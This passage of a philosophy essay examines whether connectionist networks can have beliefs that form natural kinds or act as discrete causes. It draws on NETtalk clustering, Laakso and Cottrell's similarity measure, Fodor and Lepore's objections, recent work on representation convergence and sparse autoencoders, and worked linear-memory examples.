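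Rosenberg checked whether the clusters affected NETtalk's mistakes. If two vowels have similar hidden patterns, the network ought to confuse them more often. On a thousand new words, it tended to mistake vowels for other vowels and consonants for other consonants, and it confused vowels more often when their tongue positions were similar. But it made few mistakes, and the fit between its confusions and the tongue positions fell just short of statistical significance, so the result supports Clark only weakly.

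Bullinaria also showed how easy it is to find groups that a network doesn't use. He tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates groups the researcher has chosen in advance. With 160 words, it perfectly separated those with a long "i" from those with a short one. It did equally well when he assigned the words to two groups at random, because in a space with 300 dimensions there is almost always a direction that separates so few points. Cluster analysis is less vulnerable because it doesn't start with the researcher's groups, but the researcher still chooses the distance measure and the linkage rule, and decides what to call the branches. A more convincing test would be to move the hidden pattern from one cluster to another while keeping the input the same, and see whether the network's answer changed accordingly.

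### Clusters that were already in the text

Steven Finch and Nick Chater found similar clusters without using a neural network. They counted how often common words occurred near one another, within five-word sequences, in a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups. Then they clustered the words whose neighbours were most alike. The clusters corresponded closely to familiar grammatical and semantic categories, and according to Thornton, the clusters resembled Elman's and were sometimes better. Thornton concluded that an analysis like Elman's mainly describes the statistics of the text the network learned from, not the network.

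Elman's experiment is especially open to this objection. He generated his sentences from templates that used categories such as human, animal and food, so the network recovered distinctions he had built into them.

Rosenberg found something similar about NETtalk seven years before Thornton's paper. After finding that the vowels in the hidden layer were arranged by tongue position, he went back to the dictionary and worked out how often each of ten vowel sounds goes with each letter. These percentages alone predicted how far forward in the mouth a speaker makes each vowel almost as well as the hidden units did, with correlations with standard values of 0.95 and 0.96 respectively. They predicted tongue height less well, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.96 for the hidden units. Figures based on ten vowels are rough, but they suggest that the hidden layer had picked up more than the simplest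 statistics, perhaps because it could use several letters at once. Tom and Schwartz, who rebuilt NETtalk at Purdue University and also trained it on a second language, likewise found that their results depended heavily on the statistics of the input.

Some of NETtalk's clusters might not require learning. Whenever "a" is the middle letter, the same input unit is active, so the hidden patterns for the letter's different sounds will have something in common even if the weights are random. Measuring how much of the grouping by letter came from training would require clustering the hidden patterns of an untrained network as well, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported no such comparison.

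Clark could accept most of this. If different networks have the same clustering profile because they have all learned the same regularities in English, their resemblance has a common cause, which is a good reason to expect it in the next network that learns English. The members of many natural kinds resemble each other because of a common cause. Having learned a regularity is also a real property of a network, and it helps explain why the network pronounces new words correctly. Even Thornton found his conclusion less worrying on reflection, since he thought natural kinds were almost certainly rooted in statistical regularities.

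But if shared input explains the shared clusters, networks that have learned different things should have less similar clusters. The three NETtalk networks differed only in their starting weights, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were interested in networks that have one fact in common and may differ in many others, as people do. A vet and a small child both believe that dogs have fur, but they have learned about animals from very different experiences, so their clusters might differ a great deal. For Clark's reply to cover this belief, some part of the clustering profile would have to be the same in everyone who holds it.

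## Whether separately trained networks share representations

A cluster tree can show that two networks group their inputs in much the same way, but it doesn't measure how similar they are. If the natural kinds argument is right, networks that hold the same information should have nothing relevant in common. Testing this requires a similarity measure that works on networks of different sizes and an estimate of the score two unrelated networks would get.

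### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics holds that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that closeness only makes sense within a single space. Human brains differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. If one network has two hidden units and another has three, a position is a pair of numbers in the first and a list of three in the second, so there is no distance between them.

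One might try to match the dimensions of the two networks' spaces before comparing positions in them. Fodor and Lepore replied that matched dimensions would have to stand for the same property in both networks. To match them, we would need to know when two dimensions have the same meaning, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

Fodor and Lepore accepted that people share concepts but concluded that Churchland's theory couldn't explain how. But an eliminativist can use the same challenge to defend the third premise of the natural kinds argument. That premise seems hard to reject if nobody can say, in terms of units and activations, what two believers have in common.

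### Comparing distances instead of units

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that two networks' representations can be compared without matching their dimensions. On Churchland's view, the distances between points in activation space determine meaning, so two networks represent their inputs in the same way if the points for those inputs have the same relative distances in both.

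To measure this, one gives networks $X$ and $Y$ the same inputs and, as in cluster analysis, works out the distance between every pair of hidden patterns within each network. With $m$ inputs, this gives two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances, in the same order. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between the lists:

$$r=\frac{\sum (d_X-\bar d_X)(d_Y-\bar d_Y)}{\sqrt{\sum (d_X-\bar d_X)^2\,\sum (d_Y-\bar d_Y)^2}}$$

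Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the distances for one pair of inputs, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over all pairs. A correlation of 1 means the distances in one network increase exactly linearly with those in the other, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Take three inputs and two invented networks, one with two hidden units and one with three:

| Input | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
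|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | (20, 50, 30) |
| B | (13, 10) | (20, 50, 36) |
| C | (10, 14) | (20, 42, 30) |

In the two-unit network, A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. In the other network, the distances are 6, 8 and 10. The averages are 4 and 8, so the deviations from them are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2). The numerator is 4 and the denominator is √(2 × 8) = 4, so the correlation is 1. The three inputs form triangles of the same shape in both networks, even though the networks have different numbers of units and no activations in common.

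Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole set of points doesn't change the distances between them, and enlarging the set doesn't change the correlation. The measure therefore ignores the order and signs of hidden units, as cluster analysis does, but it also gives a number. That number can mislead when there are few inputs. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, repeats an example of Laakso and Cottrell's in which a one-unit network places three inputs at 0, 50 and 100, and a two-unit network places them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The correlation is about 0.91, even though the points lie on a straight line in the first network and form a triangle in the second.

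### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried their measure on networks that sort colours. They had 627 samples, each with readings of its light across the visible spectrum, and trained networks by backpropagation to label them red, yellow, green, blue or purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. The "real" encoding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1. The binary encoding represented the same 12 readings as 96 binary digits, and the Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units. The sequential encoding contained no readings and numbered the samples from 001 to 627. The samples were already in order of colour, so a sample's number was a good clue to its label.

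In their first experiment, they trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights. Every network had three hidden units. In the second, they used only the real and sequential encodings, with more readings per sample in the real one, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation |
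|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another (first experiment) | above 0.8 |
| Real encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Sequential encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

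The hidden patterns were not copies of the inputs. In the second experiment, distances between hidden patterns correlated only weakly with distances between inputs, averaging 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one.

The results for networks of different sizes are a good answer to Fodor and Lepore's original question about dimensions. They also count against the third premise, extending the evidence from NETtalk's clusters to networks that vary in size. Since networks with three to ten hidden units agree so well, we would expect one with eleven to agree with them too.

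Laakso and Cottrell also concluded that networks with different "sensory organs" may represent the world in similar ways, but their evidence for this is weaker. The real, Gaussian and binary encodings were already rather similar before any training. The real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the binary encoding had one of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was really different, and networks trained on it agreed less with the others in the first experiment and very little in the second, where the correlation was 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason for the low correlation, but they did not train those networks for longer to check.

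The shared labels must also account for some of the agreement. Every network learned to tell the five colours apart, which favours putting two reds close together and a red and a blue far apart. That would raise the correlation even if the networks arranged shades of red quite differently. But shared labels don't guarantee a high correlation, since the networks with a correlation of 0.3 had the same five labels.

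### Churchland's use of the results

Churchland adopted the method in 1998 and called it a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. He now defined a concept's content by its position relative to the network's other concepts and its causal links to stable features of the environment, rather than by its position relative to the axes of the space.

His illustration was an imaginary pair of networks that recognise the faces of four families. Each network has a typical point for each family, and the four points are the corners of a solid. The solids sit in different places and face different ways, but if one turns and moves one of them, it fits the other exactly. For solids that don't match exactly, he suggested a simpler measure than a correlation:

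$$\text{similarity}=1-\text{average of }\frac{|AB-A'B'|}{AB+A'B'}$$

$AB$ is the length of an edge in one solid, and $A'B'$ is the length of the matching edge in the other. For the triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 6, 8, 10, each fraction is 1/3, so the similarity is 2/3. Churchland added a correction for overall size, which raises the similarity to 1.

These measures also bear on an objection that Stich and Warfield made to Andy Clark. Clark had bet that all systems complex enough to have beliefs would organise their activation patterns in similar ways. Stich and Warfield distinguished networks built like NETtalk, which learned to read text aloud, from the much wider class of networks that can do the same task. They found it unsurprising that networks of the same design had similar clusters. But text readers could have very different numbers of hidden units, and they expected most of these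 networks to have no clustering profile in common. People's brains differ in design too, so Clark's claim required similarity across the wider class.

Calvo Garzón thought that Laakso and Cottrell's results favoured Clark, because networks with three hidden units represented inputs much as networks with ten did. But NETtalk has 80 hidden units, and Stich and Warfield had in mind versions with up to 8,000. He therefore called the outcome a stand-off until somebody tested larger networks, which was reasonable in 1999.

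### Similar brains and different beliefs

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had answered the wrong question. They wanted to know how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, but Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas a dimension of a semantic space is a property by which someone classifies things, such as the width of a nose.

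Suppose you and I have the same concept of Nebraska, except that you think it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your semantic space has a dimension that mine lacks. One such difference seems harmless, but if someone agreed with us on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are and also thought that they were alive, we would probably say that their concept of a rock wasn't similar to ours. Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to say how much difference is too much, unless some beliefs about rocks are part of the meaning of "rock" and others are only information about rocks, a distinction that neither they nor Churchland believed in.

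This reply is right about what the colour networks show, but it is less damaging to a defender of natural kinds than to Churchland, who wanted a theory of meaning. To put two networks in one kind, a psychologist only needs to show that they share a feature that supports predictions, not that this feature constitutes the meaning of anything.

The geometry of a network's activation space doesn't determine what its representations mean. Calvo Garzón adapted an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how a linguist could tell whether a foreign word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", given that the two are always present together. In Calvo Garzón's version, one network is trained on sentences about rabbits and cats, and another on sentences that systematically replace each animal with 99 percent of that animal. "White" is related to "rabbit" and "cat" in the first network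 just as it is related to their counterparts in the second. Calvo Garzón predicted that the two activation spaces would match, so the similarity measure would count the networks as having the same concepts. He hadn't trained the networks, but the logical point doesn't depend on the experiment. To establish what the representations are about, Churchland also needed their causal links to the environment.

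### The collateral information objection

Fodor and Lepore used the term "collateral information" for facts that one person happens to know and another doesn't. If a concept's content depends on its distances from all the person's other concepts, differences in collateral information ought to change its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people's concepts of grandmother. Their grandmothers have different names, faces and characters, so the two people's activation patterns for the concept may relate very differently to the rest of what each person knows.

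Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argued that Laakso and Cottrell's method does not help with this, because the networks they compared had all learned from the same colour samples, though in different encodings. A proper test would compare networks trained on different samples. He predicted a low correlation between a network that had seen a representative range of examples and one that had seen a lopsided selection, even if both performed the task equally well. A dog breeder and someone who has met a few dogs can both tell dogs from other animals, but they learned to do so from very different evidence.

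His thesis illustrates this with networks that learn to add two numbers between 0 and 0.5. One network learns from five pairs spread evenly over the range, and another from fourteen pairs whose sums are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. This is a poor example if all the units are linear, meaning that they output their total input unchanged. Such a network's output is a flat surface over the two inputs, and three pairs that don't lie on one line determine it completely. Both lists contain three such pairs, so they determine the same surface despite the second list's uneven spread.

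The general objection is stronger than the example, and it is the same difficulty that the case of the vet and the small child raised for Clark's reply. In 2003 nobody had good evidence either way. Researchers have since compared very large networks trained on different data, though not to settle this dispute.

### Convergence in large models

Comparing networks by their activations is now a field of its own. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, separates measures of representational similarity, which compare activations in the intermediate layers, from measures of functional similarity, which compare outputs. Two networks could give the same answers even if their hidden patterns are arranged differently, so evidence of one kind of similarity isn't necessarily evidence of the other. Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis, a close relative of Laakso and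 Cottrell's method, to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks.

The best-known claim about large models comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. In one test, they compared models trained on images with models trained on text, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the nearest activation patterns in an image model, and the ten other captions nearest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average fraction of the ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten nearest captions, from 0 to 1.

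More capable language models agreed better with the image models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Choosing neighbours at random would give a score of about 0.01, since each picture has 1,023 possible neighbours. The agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences.

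Models trained on text have much more similar representations than the colour networks do. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The models differed in design, size and training data. The researchers trained a translator to convert one model's embeddings into another's without data on which embeddings came from the same passage. This could only work if the two sets of embeddings had similar shapes. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means pointing in the same direction, and the method correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings. These results make Stich and Warfield's expectation about large networks look wrong.

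Similarity scores can be misleading in two main ways. First, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that representational similarity analysis has produced contradictory findings about brains and artificial networks because researchers draw incorrect conclusions about mechanisms from the scores. For example, suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. If all the cows in the test pictures are standing on grass, both networks will group the cows together and get a high similarity score, although they respond to different things. Second, Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures give higher scores to wider or deeper networks whether or not they have learned anything in common. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Image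 and text models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

The other reason is that most language models learn from overlapping collections of text. They are more like two people who have read most of the same books than like a vet and a small child. Comparing image models with text models is a better test of collateral information, because the two kinds of model learn from very different evidence, and they agree less. So the results support a modest answer to Calvo Garzón, which is that different histories make networks less similar, but still more similar than we would expect by chance.

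### Do individual features recur?

A defender of beliefs would prefer to find particular items that recur across networks, rather than just similar arrangements of points. Single neurons mostly don't recur. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same text.

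This is what one would expect if the models spread each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features stored in this way. It is a small extra network that learns to reproduce the activation patterns of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Its hidden layer usually has many more units than the pattern has numbers, but training allows only a few of them to be active at a time. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the model's activation pattern, a common version computes

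$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_e$ and $W_d$ are weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are biases. Training reduces the error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{f}$. The penalty keeps most of those numbers at zero. Each column of $W_d$ gives one hidden unit's direction in the model's activation space, and the autoencoder represents every activation pattern as a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers call the directions features and the whole set a dictionary. Many features are easy to interpret. For example, one might be active on text about dogs and another on text in French.

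In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether autoencoders trained on the same model and data always learn the same dictionary of features. They changed only the autoencoders' random starting weights. With about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 percent were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

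Xiangchen Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic. They argued that researchers should choose their autoencoders for consistency, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched features of two dictionaries, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with the 30 percent figure, because 30 percent is the share of features that match closely, while 0.80 is an average over all the pairs. Paulo and Belrose also found that an older type of autoencoder was more stable than the type they mainly studied.

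The 30 percent figure doesn't support the natural kinds argument, because the autoencoders were all trained on the same model. Whatever that model believed, if anything, it believed the same things each time, so the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. If dictionaries from two different models fail to match, we can't conclude that the models differ, because two dictionaries from one model might also have failed to match.

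Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries across models in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. Features from different models are directions in different spaces, so one can't compare them directly. Lan and colleagues paired features that were active on the same words, then tested whether the paired features were arranged in similar ways in the two models. This is Laakso and Cottrell's idea applied to features instead of inputs. The arrangements were much more similar than those of randomly paired features, especially in the models' middle layers. This is good evidence that some features and the relations between them recur, but it is weaker evidence about features with no good match in the other model.

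### Concepts, propositions and beliefs

The features that researchers match across models usually represent things like topics, types of word and languages, which are closer to concepts than to propositions. Every model could have a feature for dogs and a feature for fur without any model having a feature for the proposition that dogs have fur.

The embedding experiments come closer to whole propositions, since a passage can state one, and the translator could pick out the right passage from thousands. But an embedding reflects what a passage says, whether or not the model accepts it, so it has the same limitation as a cluster tree of Network A's statements. Researchers have also looked for differences between the statements a model treats as true and those it treats as false, but mostly within a single model.

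Overall similarity scores are a particularly bad guide to individual beliefs. Suppose that two networks each judge the same 1,000 statements, and that each puts all the statements it accepts at one point in its activation space and all those it rejects at another. The first network accepts 500 statements, including "dogs have fur", and rejects the other 500. The second rejects "dogs have fur" but otherwise makes the same judgments. This disagreement affects only 999 of the 499,500 distances between pairs of statements, so the correlation between the two networks' distances is about 0.996 instead of 1. Conversely, the vet and the child might get a low score even though both believe that dogs have fur.

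One could compare only the distances between "dogs have fur" and the other 999 statements. In this example, the two networks' lists of distances would be exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. This is a much better test of a single belief, but it works here because the networks agree about everything else. If they disagreed about many other statements, those disagreements would also change the lists, and the problem of collateral information would return.

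To form a kind, networks have to resemble each other in a way that supports further predictions, so no particular level of correlation is enough in every case. For "believes that dogs have fur" to pick out a kind, networks that accept the statement would have to share a feature that other networks lack. That feature would have to persist when we vary what else the networks have learned, and predict more than their answer to one question.

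The resemblance may have to be quite precise, because common-sense predictions depend on fine distinctions. Fodor and Lepore point out that an imitation diamond is very like a diamond, yet someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with the imitation. To get many such predictions right, a measure of resemblance would have to place one person's belief about diamonds closer to another person's belief about diamonds than to that person's belief about imitations. The matching of shuffled embeddings meets a standard of this sort for the content of passages. Nobody has yet shown that networks that have learned very different things also meet it for accepting a particular proposition.

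Ramsey and colleagues stated the third premise of the natural kinds argument too strongly, since separately trained networks share some projectable features. A narrower version, that the believers of a particular proposition share no such feature, is still open.

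## Whether distributed storage can be causally discrete

Even if everyone who believes that the hotel is closed shared some feature, we could not tell from it whether Clouseau used that belief when he decided that the butler was lying. Ramsey and colleagues addressed that question in their argument from holistic storage, where they inferred from shared weights that nobody can remove a single stored proposition or say whether it was active. A memory small enough to work out by hand shows that this inference fails.

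### Two beliefs in the same two weights

Suppose part of Clouseau's memory consists of two input units connected directly to one output unit, which has no bias and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. An input pattern, or cue, is a pair of numbers. The cue is $\mathbf{x}_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ when Clouseau thinks about the hotel and $\mathbf{x}_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ when he thinks about the train. The output measures how strongly his memory supports the conclusion that the butler is lying. We want it to be 3 for the hotel and 1 for the train.

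To store an item in a memory like this, we multiply its cue by the response we want and add the result to the weights:

$$\mathbf{w}=3\,\mathbf{x}_1+1\,\mathbf{x}_2=\frac{(4,\,2)}{\sqrt2}$$

The response to a cue is the dot product of the weights and the cue. The hotel cue therefore gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the train cue gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Both weights help to store both items.

We make Clouseau forget about the train by subtracting $\mathbf{x}_2$, which leaves weights of $(3,3)/\sqrt2$. Both weights change, from about 2.83 and 1.41 to 2.12 each, but the response to the hotel is still (3 + 3)/2 = 3, and the response to the train is 0. Although Clouseau has lost exactly one item, someone comparing the weights before and after would find differences everywhere, as Ramsey and colleagues did with Networks A and B.

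This works because the two cues are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. In general, if a memory of this kind holds items with cues $\mathbf{x}_i$ and responses $r_i$, its response to any cue $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\sum_i r_i\,(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Each stored item contributes its own response, multiplied by how well its cue matches the current one. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on connectionist networks, calls orthogonal inputs "mutually transparent".

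Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to interpret the claim that what a network has stored about q did or did not play a part in its reaction to p. For this memory, we can use the formula to interpret it. The train item contributes nothing when Clouseau thinks only about the hotel, but it does contribute when he thinks about both the hotel and the train.

The train item's share of the weights is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so when the hotel cue arrives, it adds 1/2 through one connection and subtracts 1/2 through the other. The item as a whole therefore makes no difference to the total that reaches the output unit. One could object that the item is never really idle, because each of its parts has an effect. This is right about the parts, but the question about Clouseau concerns whole beliefs.

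*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) shows that a network with feedback can store a second pattern in the same connections without weakening its response to the first. The network was a module of eight units, each connected to the other seven. It was taught a pattern of eight pluses and minuses over ten presentations, then a second pattern uncorrelated with the first. The final weights were the sum of those required by each pattern. Where both patterns required the same weight, the weight doubled, and where they required opposite weights, it fell to zero. This left 32 of the 56 connections at zero, yet the module responded to the first pattern as strongly as before. Each zero weight was the sum of two opposite contributions, so subtracting one pattern's contribution would leave the other's.

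### When the cues overlap

Propositions often overlap in content, and the codes for Network A reflect this. "Dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" each turn on eight input units, six of which are the same. Scaled to length 1, the two codes have a dot product of 6/8 = 0.75. Suppose we store both in a memory like Clouseau's but with 16 input units, and count a response above 1.5 as "true". Stored alone, each would produce a response of 1. Stored together, each adds 0.75 to the response for the other, so both responses are 1.75.

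If we subtract the paws item, the response for fur falls to 1, and the memory loses both facts. This is interference, which connectionists also call cross-talk. A different change brings the paws response to zero without affecting the fur response. If $\mathbf{x}_f$ and $\mathbf{x}_p$ are the codes for fur and paws, the original weights are $\mathbf{x}_f+\mathbf{x}_p$, and replacing them with $4\mathbf{x}_f-3\mathbf{x}_p$ has this effect.

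| Weights | Response for fur | Response for paws |
|---|---|---|
| Both items stored | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Paws item subtracted | 1 | 0.75 |
| Paws response removed, fur response protected | 1.75 | 0 |

*Learning in PDP Models* gives the condition for removing one item separately. Its input must be linearly independent of the others, which means that one can't produce it by adding multiples of them. Overlap therefore doesn't rule out separate removal, but it does make removal harder, because the change has to take the other items into account.

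The codes for Network A fall far short of this condition. They are built from three animals and three pairs of feature units, so all sixteen are combinations of six basic patterns. In a linear memory that took the codes directly as input, one could set at most six responses independently, and those six would determine the other ten.

Network A's hidden layer transforms the codes before they reach the output unit, but it has only four units. The output unit therefore has five adjustable numbers, four weights and a bias, which are too few to control sixteen answers separately. With fifteen hidden units, it would have sixteen. If the hidden patterns were varied enough, one could then reverse any answer by changing the output weights and bias, and leave the other fifteen outputs exactly as they were, even though all the statements would still share those weights. The same might be possible in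 Network A if one also changed the weights into the hidden layer, since 29 numbers control its sixteen answers, but that depends on the particular weights it learned. So the facts in Network A may be hard to separate partly because Ramsey and colleagues gave it so few hidden units.

### What counts as truly distributed

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel presented a small network as a counterexample to the inference that representations stored together must also be active together. According to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, a single representation can be added to or deleted from this network even though it is distributed. Ramsey replied that Forster and Saidel had found causal discreteness in some features of their network and genuine distribution in others, but never both in the same features.

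One could say the same about Clouseau's memory. If we list its weights connection by connection, they are $(4,2)/\sqrt2$. We can also describe it by how far it extends in the directions of the hotel cue and the train cue, which gives (3, 1). Forgetting about the train changes this to (3, 0). In this description, each item has its own number, much as each proposition in a semantic network has its own node.

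Whether this makes the memory local depends on what "distributed" means. Tim van Gelder concluded in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), that the essence of distribution is superposition, in which a single point in a space of representations stands for many contents at once. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* distinguishes this from the weaker idea that a representation is distributed if it extends over many units. A mental image may extend over a large area of the brain, but it would be odd to call it distributed for that reason. Two items are superposed only if the same resources represent both.

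By this standard, Clouseau's memory is truly distributed, since both items are stored across the same two weights. But superposition comes in degrees, and according to LibreTexts it also depends on how one defines and measures the resources. The hotel and the train share all their resources if these are weights, but none if they are directions in weight space. In his later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, Van Gelder is less confident about the whole approach and allows that the essence of distribution may lie elsewhere.

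Ramsey, Stich and Garon described their class of models in terms of nodes, connection strengths and biases, so it would be odd for them to start counting directions when someone offers a counterexample. They could instead reply that Clouseau's memory falls outside the class, because their description also requires that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition among the weights, and in Clouseau's memory we can. But if "distributed" already means that the items can't be isolated, the conclusion that there are no isolable beliefs follows too easily. It would be harder to show that a given network belongs to the class, since pointing out that its weights are shared would not be enough.

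Superposition doesn't distinguish connectionist models from traditional ones. LibreTexts points out that semantic networks have it too, because the same feature can help to represent many concepts. This is a problem for the argument from holistic storage, since Ramsey and colleagues used a semantic network as their example of a memory with discrete beliefs. In their version, however, each proposition also has a node of its own.

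A similar dispute arose over brain damage. Some patients lose one ability and keep another, while other patients show the reverse, and neuroscientists have often inferred that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Martha Farah challenged this inference in 1994 with distributed networks that showed equally selective losses after local damage. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone answered that such networks might contain local representations. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and made versions of it that each had one hidden unit damaged. The more local the damaged unit's function was, the more severe and specific the loss. Like Ramsey, they looked for something local behind the selective effect. That may be a good approach when the damage is to particular units, but it doesn't apply to Clouseau's memory, where we removed the train item by changing every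 weight.

### Which items does a memory hold?

A more serious problem is that the weights don't determine which items the memory holds. Suppose someone else's memory stored the cue (1, 0) with a response of 2.83 and the cue (0, 1) with a response of 1.41. Its weights would be the same as Clouseau's, so the cue $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ would produce the same numbers inside both memories. Yet we would say that both items were active in the other person's memory, contributing 2 and 1, while only the hotel item was active in Clouseau's, contributing 3.

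The rest of Clouseau's mind might settle which items his memory holds. If thinking about the hotel produces one cue, thinking about the train produces the other, and every other cue he uses is a mixture of these, then we can reasonably say that his items are the hotel and the train. This answer works as long as there are no more basic cues than the memory has dimensions. If a linear memory had to store Network A's sixteen statements in six dimensions, there would be many ways to divide its weights into a contribution from each statement, and nothing in the memory would favor any one of them. One could credit each statement with the changes it caused during training, but then two memories with identical weights could give the same answer by using different beliefs.

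So it is partly right to claim that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was active. The claim is much more plausible for a memory that holds more items than it has room to keep apart than for every memory whose items share weights. Ramsey and colleagues did not distinguish these cases, and Network A, with its four hidden units and repetitive codes, is both crowded and distributed.

### What would have happened without the belief

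Andy Clark proposed a way to identify an active belief without finding a separate part of the network for it. As Stich reports the proposal, a belief causes an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the belief. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. You would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but you would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. The belief about the crash therefore caused the call and the belief about cats did not, even if the same parts of the network store both.

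To apply this test, we have to know what the agent's memory would be like without the belief. The example of fur and paws shows that this isn't always clear. Suppose we want to know whether what the memory had stored about paws helped it judge that dogs have fur. If we subtract the paws item, the memory no longer makes that judgment, so the answer seems to be yes. If we remove the paws response but protect the fur response, the answer is no. Perhaps we should choose the smallest change that makes the memory stop judging that dogs have paws. That change lowers the paws response to just below 1.5 and the fur response to about 1.56, so the answer is again no, but only narrowly. We can't tell by common sense which of these changes to consider.

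Stich had a different objection. Suppose Clouseau concluded that the butler was lying by using his belief about the train, which was more salient, while his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the train belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief was then not a cause, even though it was the only one of the two that he used. Such cases are not unusual, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

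The two-weight memory has the same problem when both beliefs are active. Suppose Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying if the output is above 0.5. When he thinks about the hotel and the train equally, the cue is (1, 0) and the output is 2.83, with 2.12 from the hotel and 0.71 from the train. Either contribution alone would be enough for the conclusion. By Clark's test, then, neither belief caused it, which is absurd because together they produce the whole output.

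### Holding the rival belief fixed

Cases like these are a familiar problem for attempts to define causes by what would have happened without them, and they arise for fires and broken windows as well as beliefs. One common repair is to hold the other possible causes fixed while testing one of them. In Stich's example, the hotel belief was idle. If we keep it idle and remove the train belief, Clouseau doesn't reach his conclusion. He still reaches it if we remove the hotel belief and leave the train belief active. The test therefore gives the common-sense result that only the train belief was a cause.

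When both beliefs are active, we can't test the train item while the hotel item is on, because the hotel item is sufficient by itself. We have to switch the hotel item off and then check whether the train item makes a difference. It does, because 0.71 is above the threshold of 0.5 and 0 is not. But switching off the other belief can also mislead us. In Stich's example, if we switched off the train belief, the stored hotel belief would become active and produce the result, and we might wrongly count it as a cause of what actually happened.

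We can avoid this by keeping the belief being tested as active or idle as it really was. A belief then counts as a cause if removing it would have changed the conclusion, either with its rivals as they were or with some of them switched off. This rule handles both Clouseau cases. It also handles the case where two beliefs are each too weak to produce the conclusion alone, since removing either while the other stays active changes the conclusion.

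Finer interventions answer the Clouseau objection to Clark's proposal, but they require more of the network than Clark's original test did. Storing a belief must differ from using it, and we must be able to set something to "idle" without erasing the belief. In a semantic network, this is the activation of a node. In Clouseau's two-weight memory, it is the match between the present cue and the stored item. Nobody has identified anything like this in Network A, and Ramsey and colleagues could fairly object that the improved test assumes the distinction they were asking for.

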